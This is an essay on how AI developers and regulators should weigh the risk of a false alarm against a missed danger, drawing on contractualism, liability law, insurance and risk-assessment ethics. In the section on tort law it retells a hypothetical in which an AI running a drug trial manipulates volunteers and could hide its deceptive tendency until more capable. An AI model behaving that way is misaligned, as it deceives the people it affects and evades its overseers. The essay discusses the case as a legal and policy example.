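A defender of the other view could answer that most people dislike risk and would prefer the scheme that works like insurance. Endörfer replies that people would still give up that protection for a large enough payment in advance. He mentions $10,000 as a possible sum. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion, which would give those funding it a good reason to object. But when the risk is one in a million, many people would probably settle for far less, leaving Jeb with only a few dollars. Endörfer's example is good evidence that compensation should mainly go to people who suffer harm. In AI, though, payments for exposure can also help reduce the risk, because a hospital could spend the money on better security, whereas Jeb could do nothing about falling debris.

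Judging complaints afterwards can be the less strict approach, because Endörfer applies it only to foreseeable harm. He says that harm to a population is foreseeable if the expected number of victims is about one, and also describes this as a near-certainty that someone will suffer. These two tests can give different results. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of enabling an attack that would kill 1,000 patients. The expected number of deaths is 50, but there is a 95% chance that nobody dies, so the deaths are foreseeable by the first test but not by the second. Endörfer allows that contractualists may discount an unforeseeable harm for being unlikely, which would make a rare catastrophe easier to justify than frequent injuries to a few people at a time.

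Much then depends on whether contractualists judge a single release or a policy of allowing such releases. If developers released 60 models, each with an independent 5% chance of enabling such an attack, the chance of at least one attack would be about 95%. Contractualists are supposed to assess general principles, so they should judge the policy.

### Harms that money cannot make good

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson calls a harm *incompensable* if no amount of money could make it up to the victim. Death is the clearest case. She writes that people who cause such harm through negligence "cannot square accounts with their victims".

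Shrader-Frechette uses this idea to argue that some risks are forbidden altogether. If the people exposed have not agreed to a significant risk of death, consent cannot justify imposing it, and neither can compensation, because nobody could compensate them for dying. She thinks this applies especially to technologies that could cause a catastrophe of unknown probability, because whoever imposes the risk cannot say how serious it is. The most dangerous AI models would be among these technologies.

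A defender of compensation could point to the workers whose pay economists use to estimate the value of a statistical life. They accept money for a small chance of death, even though no sum could make up for death itself. This partly reverses the lesson of Jeb's case, since someone who is going to die can only be paid in advance. But the workers chose their jobs and could hold out for more money. If a developer exposes a patient to a risk and then sends her $1,000, she may feel she would not have accepted the risk for $100,000. Without her agreement, it is hard to know whether the payment was enough.

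Much of Shrader-Frechette's argument also depends on what counts as a significant risk, and she admits that borderline cases are difficult. The model discussed earlier has a 5% chance of enabling an attack that kills 1,000 people. If everyone in a country of 50 million is equally likely to be a victim, each person's added risk is one in a million. She notes that regulators often ignore an annual risk smaller than that, and objects that many small risks can together cause great harm. She borrows a story from the philosopher Jonathan Glover about 100 hungry bandits and 100 villagers, each with a bowl of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, thinking that nobody will miss it, and the villagers end up with no lunch. Limits on marginal risk have the same weakness as the regulators' approach, because they cover only the risk that each AI developer adds.

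Harm that cannot be compensated does not always count against going ahead, because refusing may also lead to deaths. Endörfer gives the example of letting ambulances break traffic rules. If this kills one person but saves two who would otherwise have died, the people on both sides face the same loss, and contractualists can favor saving the greater number, though some reject this step. A model that speeds up medical research might be justified in the same way, but not one that mainly offers entertainment or convenience. Endörfer is willing to prohibit even familiar activities, perhaps including flights over people's homes, when compensation is impossible and the benefits are much less important than the lives at risk.

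### When one person refuses

If every exposed person had a veto, one person could deny a large benefit to everyone else. In a large group, such a refusal would be almost certain. If each of the hospital's 10,000 patients had a 99.9% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would agree is about 1 in 22,000. Someone might also refuse just so they could demand a large payment. And nobody would have asked for the consent of the people harmed by the delay.

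Medical researchers must get consent even when this prevents useful research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a new drug that would help many people but cannot be developed because nobody will volunteer to test it. Researchers may not force anyone to take part. They can usually find someone else when one person refuses to join a trial, but nobody can volunteer in place of a patient whose hospital is vulnerable to attack.

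Shrader-Frechette has a more principled reply. She compares the claim that safety would hurt the economy with the old claim that abolishing slavery would ruin the American South. Both involve treating some people as means to other people's prosperity. In her view, unequal treatment is justified only if it benefits everyone, including those who come off worse, and industry must prove that it does. This is convincing when developers want to risk patients' lives for profit or convenience. It is much less convincing when the risk is tiny and other people need the model to survive, because they are no more using the person who refuses as a means than she is using them.

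Contractualism distinguishes these cases by whether a refusal is reasonable. Someone could reasonably refuse to face a grave danger for the sake of slightly better software, but could not reasonably block a treatment for a common fatal disease because of a one-in-a-billion risk. This deals with stubborn or greedy refusals, but somebody has to judge which refusals are reasonable, and that person then has more authority over the weights than the people exposed.

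A developer can sometimes avoid the conflict by removing the danger to the person who refuses. It could delay the release until vulnerable hospitals had replaced their computers, or withhold the model's abilities that put those hospitals at risk. A veto would then mean that other people got the model later or without a few features, instead of not at all. This would not work for a danger that could reach anyone, such as an engineered disease.

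The people exposed may also be able to have a real influence without each having a veto. Asveld concludes that technology calls for a more extensive procedure than medicine but should give each individual less power to decide. People should be able to discuss the purpose of a technology as well as its risks, so developers would have to consult them well before a model was ready for release.

In a related proposal for business and aid projects in poorer countries, Jonker says that people affected by a risky decision should take part in making it. Where that isn't feasible, decision-makers should be especially cautious about losses to the most vulnerable. Decision-makers usually have reason to want more risk than the people affected do, and poorer people who need a deal have reason to hide how cautious they are. Both reasons would apply to a developer negotiating with a hospital that badly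 needed the developer's money.

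## Who gains from release and who pays for a missed danger

Critics of AI developers often say that developers take most of the gain from releasing a model, while other people suffer if it turns out to be dangerous. This is a stronger version of Jonker's point that decision-makers want more risk than the people affected do. If this is true, developers have a conflict of interest whenever they set the error weights. But the evidence suggests that developers do not take most of the gain.

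### Sorting people by role

Hansson and the philosopher Hélène Hermansson devised a *three-party model* for questions like this. It sorts people into decision-makers, who choose whether to take a risk; beneficiaries, who gain from it; and the risk-exposed, who could come to harm. One person can have two of these roles, or all three. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026), in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, apply the model to a new type of nuclear plant and list its seven questions, which fall into groups according to the pair of roles they concern:

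- **The risk-exposed and the beneficiaries.** How far do the people exposed benefit from the risk? Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair? Could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair?
- **The risk-exposed and the decision-makers.** How far do the people exposed decide on the risk themselves? Do they have all the relevant information? Are there some whom nobody can inform or include?
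- **The decision-makers and the beneficiaries.** Do the decision-makers benefit from other people's exposure?

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, turned the model into a longer procedure. An analyst first identifies who has which role, then looks for troubling combinations of roles, and finally examines each person's risks, benefits and rights, and who holds power over whom. Hansson intends this to supplement the usual estimates of probability and severity.

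Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups*, apply the procedure to rollups, which are services that process cryptocurrency transactions in bulk outside the main Ethereum network. In 86% of the 129 projects they examined, the operators could change the software instantly, leaving users no time to withdraw their money first. The operators make the decisions and collect fees without sharing the users' main risk, one of two combinations that the procedure treats as troubling. The other is being exposed to a risk without any benefit or say. Ishmaev and colleagues add that some users benefit so little that they are in almost the same position. For example, someone might save a little on one cheap transaction but could lose everything they moved to the rollup.

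For the release of GPT-6 Astra, the roles look roughly like this:

| Person | Decides on release? | Possible gains | Exposure to a missed danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leaders | Yes | Income, more valuable shares, a lead over rivals | Lawsuits, lost reputation, and their own lives in the worst cases |
| Investor in OpenAI | Indirectly | More valuable shares | Loss of the investment, plus the same attacks as everyone else |
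| Paying user | No | Help worth more than the subscription | Cyberattacks and harmful mistakes by the model |
| Hospital patient who never uses AI | No | Perhaps better medicines later | Cyberattacks on the hospital |
| Rival developer | No | Few, and it may lose customers | Cyberattacks, stricter regulation, damage to the industry's reputation |
| Office worker whose employer adopts the model | No | Easier work or higher pay | Cyberattacks on the employer and on public services |
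| Person living in 2100 | No | New discoveries and a richer society | Lasting damage, or never being born |

OpenAI's leaders both decide on release and gain from it, so the answer to the model's last question is yes. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand treat that question as a test of trustworthiness, because the public may stop believing decision-makers who profit from other people's exposure. The patient comes closest to being exposed without any benefit or say, and a medicine that may arrive in ten years does little to change that. The office worker could also lose a job to the AI, but that could happen even if the AI were safe, so it is a harm from release rather than from a missed danger.

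Experts on AI risk see a similar pattern. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 of them in late 2025, over three rounds in which the experts read one another's reasons anonymously and could revise their answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median vulnerability rating for AI users and other affected people was 4 or 5 for nearly all of 24 risks. Developers typically got 3 or 4, because they could face lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations. For responsibility, the experts gave developers and governments 4 or 5, and affected people mostly 2 or 3. Saeri and colleagues call this mismatch a form of *moral hazard*, in which people take more risk when others bear the consequences. The ratings are broad impressions, and the gap in vulnerability is modest. They suggest that developers bear less of the harm than other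 people do, but not that they bear none.

### Users receive most of the gains

In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States had kept only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. He inferred this from productivity, prices and profits across most of the private economy. When production became cheaper, companies kept some of the savings as profit but passed most of them on to customers through lower prices. Nordhaus estimated that innovators at first kept about 7% of the savings, and that this share then shrank by about 20% a year as others caught up. On an innovation that saves $100 a year, the innovator would make $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 by the tenth, while customers would continue to save.

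That is an average over half a century, and an AI developer with few serious rivals might keep more. But chatbots seem to follow the same pattern so far, according to Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) in *What is Generative AI Worth?*. In March 2026, they asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a random sum between $1 and $500. From this they estimated that the average user would want $124.50. Multiplying by 12 months and 115 million users gives a *consumer surplus*, the benefit users get beyond what they pay, of $172 billion a year. The estimate for July 2025 was $116 billion. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, puts it at $183 billion for July 2026, with more users but a slightly lower value per user than in March.

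These gains are uneven. Half of the users in March would have given up AI for a month for about $11, while 12% turned down even $500. People may also answer differently when no money changes hands. But the estimated total would have to be many times too high for developers to have gained more than users. Collis calculated that American users gained $97 billion in 2024, while AI companies took in about $7 billion from sales in the country, so users received about 93% of the combined total. For 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a forecast of $14.2 billion in worldwide revenue, excluding sales to businesses.

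Revenue is also a poor measure of what developers gain. They pay for computers and staff out of it, so their current profits are smaller and may be negative. But their owners also gain from the profits that investors expect in the future. By October 2025 investors valued OpenAI at about $500 billion, many times its annual sales. A successful release can therefore make the owners much richer well before the company earns the money. Even so, users seem to take more of the gain from AI as a whole than developers do, and the hospital patient who never uses a chatbot gets none of the $183 billion.

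### Why a small share can still decide a release

A developer's decisions become distorted when its share of the gains from release differs from its share of the harm from a missed danger. If it kept 3% of the gains and bore 3% of the harm, it would make the same choices as someone who counted everybody's gains and losses, because the ratio of gains to harm would stay the same.

Suppose the developer bears a share *s* of the cost of a false alarm and a share *t* of the cost of a missed danger. If it considers only its own interests, it will hold the model back when

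p > s × C(false alarm) / (s × C(false alarm) + t × C(missed danger)).

If the developer's share of the gains (s) is larger than the share of the damage it would pay for (t), its threshold is too high and it releases too readily. If t is larger, it is too cautious. A developer that keeps only 3% of the gains can still be reckless if it would pay for only 0.1% of the damage.

For a single release, s may also be much larger than 3%. The users in the survey imagined losing every AI tool at once. When one company delays one model, most of them can go on using another, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. But the company that delays may lose its customers. Suppose a three-month delay costs users $1 billion in benefits and moves $3 billion in sales from the developer to a rival. The sales cancel out for society, so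 the delay costs society $1 billion but costs the developer $3 billion. Then s is 3, or 300%, and the developer has reason to treat a false alarm as three times as costly as it is for society.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes this race for market share as existential for AI companies. A company that expects the leader to take most of the market may see even a short delay as a threat to its survival. The large surplus that users enjoy does not reduce that pressure, because the company receives none of it.

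### How limited liability changes the weights

When a company runs out of money, the law usually protects its owners' other property. This is called *limited liability*. If a company has $100 billion in assets and its model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $100 billion. But the most the company could pay is $100 billion, so it expects to pay only $1 billion. (At the $10 million per life that US economists commonly use, $10 trillion is the cost of a million deaths.)

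The effect on the danger threshold depends on the size of the harm. Suppose that holding back a safe model would cost society $100 billion, of which the developer would lose 3%, or $3 billion. The table compares the threshold that counts everyone's gains and losses with the threshold that would suit the developer. In one column, the developer is certain to pay for the harm, up to its $100 billion. In the other, it has a one in ten chance of paying, perhaps because victims find it hard to prove their case.

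| Harm from a missed danger | Threshold counting everyone | Developer certain to pay | Developer with a 1 in 10 chance of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 50% | 2.9% | 23% |
| $1 trillion | 9.1% | 2.9% | 23% |
| $10 trillion | 1% | 2.9% | 23% |

The developer's threshold is the same throughout each column because harm beyond $100 billion costs it nothing extra. A developer that was certain to pay would be too cautious about the smaller disasters, since it would bear all or a tenth of the losses but receive only 3% of the gains. It would take too much risk only when the harm exceeded about $3.3 trillion. A developer that would probably avoid paying would also be too bold about a $1 trillion disaster, and extremely bold about a $10 trillion one.

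The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed saw harm on this scale as a real possibility. The survey counted a harm as catastrophic if, for instance, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, the point at which the company in the example would run out of money. On average, the experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing such a harm by 2030 if companies and governments added no new safeguards, and 12% if they took practical, affordable measures. These are personal estimates, and the experts may have had very different disasters in mind.

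### What lawsuits can repair

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed changes to US law that would make developers pay for more of the harm. Weil writes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that under negligence law, victims must show that the developer left out a well-established precaution that would have prevented their injury. If a company runs the standard tests and someone gets around its safeguards anyway, it will probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. Courts also do not normally ask whether releasing the model was reasonable, just as in a traffic case they ask whether the driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth the danger to others.

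Weil would apply *strict liability* to developers. Under this rule, people who use dynamite or keep tigers must pay for the harm that results from the danger, however careful they were. This would move developers from the last column of the table towards the one before it. Weil argues that the rule would not hold back worthwhile models, because when the benefits exceed the risks, developers and their customers should be willing to cover the cost.

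The figures on users' gains give some reason to doubt this. About three quarters of the users surveyed in March had no paid subscription, and half valued a month of AI at $11 or less. A developer that gives away most of the benefit may be unable to raise its prices enough to pay for all of the harm. It might then withhold a model that would do more good than harm, as the cautious thresholds in the table suggest, and the law would have caused a false alarm. The objection is weaker where companies compete hard for customers, since they already have strong reasons to release.

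Strict liability also cannot make a bankrupt company pay. Weil writes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for compensation to be feasible. To address these, he proposes *punitive damages*, payments on top of compensation, in cases that could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial struggles to find volunteers and manipulates people into joining. Some of them suffer severe side effects and sue. The system has shown that it will deceive people to reach its goals, and a more capable one might have hidden this until it could do far more damage. The court would therefore make the company pay for having risked a catastrophe as well as for the injuries.

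This works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Suppose there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe costing $10 trillion. Courts could cover the whole risk by adding $10 billion to the damages for each near miss, which a company with $100 billion could pay. With only 10 near misses per catastrophe, they would have to add $1 trillion, ten times everything the company owns. Weil accepts this limit and says that if warning signs are rare, governments may need to require approval before models are released, as the FDA does for drugs.

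Developers might also learn to prevent the near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. For instance, a company could train its models never to deceive volunteers in drug trials but leave their general tendency to deceive unchanged. Weil concedes this problem in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and answers that damages should depend heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. That is the right thing to measure, but a court would find it very hard to measure because nobody can observe how the chance of a catastrophe changes.

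Lawsuits cannot address some harms. Weil gives the example of a company that publishes enough about its model to help competitors catch up, which leads another company to rush out a dangerous model. The victims could not realistically sue the company that published the information. Governments are also generally immune from suit, and developers might move abroad.

Still, Weil's approach divides the work attractively. Developers would use their superior knowledge to decide how to avoid harm, and courts would decide what the harm costs. A jury that puts a price on a death, or a judge who estimates the size of a risk that never materialised, is setting part of the error weights. Whether courts should have that power is a separate question from whether developers should keep it. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) replies to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan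 and Markus Anderljung, who see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulators have proper rules.

### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

A company could also have to buy insurance before releasing a dangerous model. According to a Harvard College announcement (2026), Weil's proposal by February 2026 included insurance requirements that would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

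Insurance adds to the money available for victims, though not enough to cover the worst cases. A $50 billion policy would let the company in the example pay $150 billion of a $10 trillion loss, or 1.5% instead of 1%. Insurance may matter more because it gives the insurer a reason to inspect the company. The insurer can charge more for a riskier model, require safeguards or refuse cover. But insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer will pay for part of the damage.

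Trout examines when the inspections are likely to outweigh this moral hazard. Insurers have sometimes funded safety research and enforced strict standards. They have also underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged companies to comply only on paper. For AI, Trout recommends requiring a few major developers to buy catastrophe cover from a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. An insurer owned by a single developer would not satisfy the requirement. Trout works for a company that insures AI, which did not fund the research but could benefit from such a law. The proposal does at least address underpricing, since a single insurer would have no rivals to undercut.

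The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power, and in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limits how much the industry must pay after an accident. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes the cap as the maximum insurance available to the industry. Each operator buys private insurance, and if the damage exceeds the policy, the operators of all US reactors must contribute to a shared fund. By 2024 the insurance and the fund together came to roughly $16 billion. The companies owe nothing above that limit, so victims would have to rely on Congress for further compensation.

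*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) concludes that private insurance alone cannot cover losses on this scale, so insurers or governments have to organise common funds. It also says that copying the system for AI would be difficult, because insurers would have to agree on what counts as an AI incident and how much cover each level of severity requires. A cyberattack in which the attacker got some help from a model, but might have succeeded without it, is much harder to classify than a radioactive release.

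A liability cap would make a developer's weights worse, because with a limit of $16 billion, a company would pay only 0.16% of a $10 trillion loss. Weil rejects the model for AI for this reason, arguing that it makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims and not to prevent disasters. The shared fund is more promising, because every operator would have to pay for an accident at any plant and so has a financial reason to care about the others' safety. AI developers could have a similar arrangement without a cap.

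But the United States relied on a government regulator, not lawsuits, to decide how safe reactors had to be, and Congress capped what the companies could owe. Weil thinks this combination almost entirely stifled nuclear power, and doubts that any regulator could write rules that would make advanced AI safe. Even if that is right, the arrangement was a fair exchange, because the public took on the losses above the cap and got a say in how much risk the companies could take. AI developers' liability is already capped in practice, because they can go bankrupt, but US law gives the public little control over their model weights in return.

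### Reputation and shared danger

Developers have reason to avoid missed dangers even when no court would make them pay damages, because a model that deletes someone's files or gives dangerous medical advice will lose them customers. Trout argues that the market works fairly well for this kind of harm, because the people who suffer it can stop buying. It works much less well when a company harms outsiders, such as a hospital whose computers fail after an attack, because they may not be customers in the first place.

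A serious accident would also damage the whole industry, as the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania damaged the nuclear power industry. That gives developers a common interest in safety, but each one bears only part of the damage and can hope that the others will be careful. Reputation also has the same limit as liability, because a company can't lose more than its entire value. Fear for its reputation therefore gives a company no more reason to prevent a disaster that kills a million people than one that only ruins the company.

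The strongest reason to trust developers with the largest risks is that if a model killed everyone, they would die too and could not enjoy any profits. On this view, their interests are closest to the public's for the risks where limited liability distorts those interests most.

This is partly right, but a company's leaders and the public would still be taking different gambles. At $10 million per life, a 1% chance of death costs each person about $100,000. The average chatbot user gains about $1,500 a year from AI, so at that rate the gains would take decades to outweigh the risk. A founder whose shares rose by $1 billion would gain 10,000 times that $100,000. This comparison exaggerates the temptation, because people usually value their own lives more as they get richer, which is why Jones's model makes a wealthier society more cautious. But self-interest would lead the founder to count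 only a few of about eight billion deaths, those of family and friends, and any concern for everyone else would have to come from conscience.

The protection also weakens quickly for anything less than extinction. If a disaster killed a million people at random, each person's chance of dying would be about 1 in 8,000. A founder would probably survive, and could have savings outside the company. Neither reputation, the courts nor fear for their own lives gives developers enough reason to avoid a disaster that would cost more than the company could pay but would be unlikely to kill its leaders.

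### Which conflict of interest is real

Users receive most of the gains from AI, so the popular claim that developers do is wrong. But when a developer decides whether to release a particular model, it often bears a larger share of the losses from a false alarm than from a missed danger. This is most likely when rivals are ready to take its customers, when the people harmed would be outsiders, and when the damage would exceed what the company could pay. In those cases the developer has reason to set its danger threshold too high, even if its leaders are honest and its estimates are accurate. For small failures that mainly hurt its own customers, this bias is weaker, and the developer may even lean towards caution.

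If profiting from other people's exposure to risk makes a decision-maker less trustworthy, a majority of AI users would also have a conflict of interest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate that 56% of American adults were using generative AI by late 2025, so users could form the kind of majority that votes to put hospital patients at risk. Each user has far less to gain than a developer does, so the temptation is weaker. But a majority of voters can't be sued for overriding the hospital patient's safety, as a developer can.

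## Whether doubt should be resolved in favour of the people exposed

Developers and users can both gain from playing down the danger to a hospital patient, so she needs a rule that protects her whoever makes the decision. Shrader-Frechette argues for one in *Risk and Rationality*, saying that when nobody knows whether a technology is safe, the people judging it should normally worry more about missing a danger than about raising a false alarm.

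Shrader-Frechette starts with ethylene dibromide, a fungicide. American assessors established in 1973 that it causes cancer, but regulation took more than a decade. Meanwhile, it was found in bread and flour in amounts that assessors predicted could cause up to 200,000 cancers a year. When the government finally limited it, industry switched to methyl bromide, a closely related chemical that no rule covered. Shrader-Frechette thought methyl bromide almost certainly caused cancer too, but expected regulators to need another decade to act. She asks what they should do before they have proof.

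### Type I and type II errors

A statistical test begins with a *null hypothesis*, a claim that researchers keep unless the evidence against it is strong enough. Shrader-Frechette's null hypothesis is that the technology is safe. Rejecting it when it is true is a *type I error*, which here means a false alarm. Keeping it when it is false is a *type II error*, which here means a missed danger. Producer risk is therefore the risk of a type I error, and public risk is the risk of a type II error.

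The labels "type I error" and "type II error" swap meanings if the null hypothesis is that the technology is dangerous. "False positive" is just as ambiguous. Shrader-Frechette uses it first for a mistaken finding of harm and, a few pages later, for a mistaken finding of safety. It is therefore safer to ask who gets hurt by an error than which type of error it is.

The choice of null hypothesis also affects which error is more likely, because researchers usually limit type I errors to 5% or 1% and often accept whatever rate of type II errors results. If the null hypothesis is that a technology is safe, a small study might have a 5% chance of finding danger in a safe technology and a 50% chance of missing it in a dangerous one.

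### Why assessors favour producers

Shrader-Frechette thinks most risk assessors favour producers, partly out of scientific habit. Scientists repeat experiments and disregard results that chance could easily explain, because they would rather overlook a truth than accept a falsehood. Many assessors also have close ties to the technology they are judging, and they tend to assign zero risk to any hazard they have not identified. Most weigh each outcome by its estimated probability, so a catastrophe they consider unlikely has little effect on their conclusion. When the probabilities are unknown, she prefers the *maximin* rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

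She accepts that scientists should be slow to announce an effect. But a decision about other people's safety is also an ethical one, and being slow to accept a claim can lead people to act recklessly. A researcher may rightly wait for a second experiment before publishing a claim that a model can help design a weapon, but a developer that releases the model in the meantime is acting as if the claim were false.

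Producers seem to have a better argument by analogy with criminal trials. If proof beyond reasonable doubt means 95% certainty, a court treats a wrongful conviction as 19 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. A developer might likewise ask that every model be presumed safe until proven dangerous.

Shrader-Frechette replies that criminal law protects the defendant because the defendant has the most to lose. It is also worse for the state to punish an innocent person than to fail to punish a guilty one. With a dangerous technology, the public has the most to lose. Civil courts, which ask only whether a claim is more probable than not, give the two errors equal weight, so the law as a whole does not favour producers.

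She also says that the accused are more vulnerable than the public. This is less convincing, because a billionaire charged with murder gets the same presumption of innocence as anyone else. The presumption is justified by what a conviction does to a person. A company that has to delay a model loses sales, but nobody goes to prison, so the analogy fails even for a small developer with little money.

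### Eight reasons to favour the public

Shrader-Frechette gives eight reasons for her presumption. Five of them concern the kind of harm that people suffer from a missed danger.

She first argues that protecting people matters more than making them better off. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought that governments should mainly protect people from suffering and leave them to find their own enjoyments. People need to be alive and reasonably healthy to benefit from anything else. She adds that industry should bear most of the risk because it receives most of the benefits. This reason is weak for AI, where users seem to gain more than developers.

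The public is also less able to protect itself than a developer, which can hire lawyers and publish its own tests if it thinks a regulator has treated it unfairly. In 1973 a toxic chemical called PBB got into cattle feed in Michigan, and nine million people ate contaminated meat. There was strong evidence of contamination by September, but the state's agriculture department and the Michigan Farm Bureau denied what farmers were reporting, and the larger newspapers did not examine the problem for four years.

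Her fourth reason is that people have a right to bodily security, which savings, insurance and lawsuits cannot restore to someone who has died. The fifth is that industry bears the burden of proof because it wants to treat people unequally.

The other three reasons concern who should decide. Shrader-Frechette repeats her demand for consent and adds that economists already accept that consumers may make their own choices, including bad ones. She also argues that experts cannot claim to be overriding the public's caution for its own good. John Stuart Mill allowed interference with people's choices only to protect others or to stop them selling themselves into slavery, and exposing people to more danger than they want does neither.

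Finally, ignoring the public can lead to unrest, as in the long dispute over the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire. This is the weakest of the eight arguments, because users might also protest if a regulator took away a popular model.

### The coke ovens

Shrader-Frechette's example of experts overriding the public involves coke ovens, which bake coal into fuel for steelmaking and give off fumes that cause lung cancer. In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed new limits to protect people living near steel mills. Assessors employed by the steel industry objected that the limits would be expensive and weaken the industry. Even if the EPA's upper estimate was right, they wrote, the fumes would cause one extra cancer per 1,000 residents over a lifetime. They called this a 2% increase, too small for epidemiology to detect, and asked whether it was worth the effort of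 regulating.

Shrader-Frechette answers that the government typically regulates any risk of death above one in a million, so the industry wanted to impose a risk a thousand times that threshold. The assessors also gave no ethical reason why residents should accept that risk to save steelmakers money, and they ignored consent and compensation.

The comparison with one in a million is too simple. The Federal Register's *National Emission Standards for Coke Oven Batteries* (2005) records that the EPA, after considering several factors, later judged a maximum individual cancer risk of 200 in a million from coke ovens to be acceptable. The industry's assessors dismissed a risk five times as high.

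She also rejects the claim that epidemiology could not detect a risk of one in 1,000, arguing that government epidemiologists find risks of one in a million. But scientists usually calculate one-in-a-million risks from the effects of larger doses rather than observing them directly. A 2% increase here means 51 cancers per 1,000 people instead of 50. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 750,000 people in each of two groups.

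The assessors were therefore probably right about detection, but this supports her presumption. Fumes could give cancer to one resident in a thousand, and no realistic local study would detect it. If residents had to prove the harm before the government acted, they would lose even when they were right. AI evaluators have a similar problem with rare failures. If a model passes 300 independent tests without a single dangerous failure, the evaluators can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 1% of the time, which may be far too often for a model with millions of users.

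### When a false alarm costs lives

Much of Shrader-Frechette's argument depends on the premise that wrongly rejecting a safe technology mainly costs industry money. That is roughly true when the technology is a cheaper way to make steel, but some false alarms kill members of the public.

Driverless cars may be an example. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, reports that its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over more than 270 million miles. That is a reduction of 82%, or about 185 crashes instead of more than 1,000. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only those that people would normally report to the police. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis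 show lower crash rates* (2026) gives the reduction in injury crashes as 81%. Part of that reduction may be because the cars often drive empty, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out, which leaves fewer people to injure.

California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure and that another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles during a traffic break. Waymo said nobody was hurt at the construction site and no cars collided. The company must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before it can resume driverless freeway trips. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*,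 reports that Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets.

Waymo's 82% figure compares its cars with human drivers on ordinary streets, so it does not show that the ban was a false alarm. The IIHS study did not cover driverless freeway trips either. But if the cars are just as safe on freeways, the ban sends passengers back to human drivers, who crash more often. Some of the victims will be other motorists, who did not consent to that risk any more than to the risk from Waymo. GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* quotes Jonathan Adkins, head of an association of state road-safety offices, complaining that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

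Medicines are a clearer counterexample. In Montazerhodjat and Lo's analysis, wrongly rejecting a drug for pancreatic cancer was about ten times as bad as wrongly approving one. The patients who die waiting are as vulnerable as anyone in Shrader-Frechette's examples, and nobody can compensate them either.

She could reply that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, a distinction she relies on when she puts protection first. But a regulator who forbids a company to sell a drug to a dying patient who wants it does more than fail to help. The distinction applies better to a developer that withholds its own model.

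### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) applies this reasoning to the most dangerous kind of AI. He considers only people now alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day, and asks when launching superintelligence would lengthen their lives on average.

His simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

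(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the medical assumption. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom does not recommend launching at a 97% risk if waiting would make the launch safer. When his model allows for delay, the best wait is often no more than a few years, though it can be much longer if the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. In many versions of the model, developers should build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers can learn most from studying the finished system.

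About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.8% of the world's population. If a successful launch would prevent all those deaths, then counting only deaths, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of killing everyone by at least about 0.8 percentage points. Waiting would be justified if a year of research cut that risk from 10% to 8%, but not if it cut it only to 9.5%.

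The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for rushing abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Other critics note that Bostrom's simple model would also justify killing 97 people in every 100 for certain if the other three then lived for 1,400 years, because the total years of life would rise from 4,000 to 4,200. Almost nobody would think that acceptable. Bostrom could answer that a gamble in which everyone lives or dies together is fairer. That is true, but it does not show that anyone may impose the gamble on everyone else.

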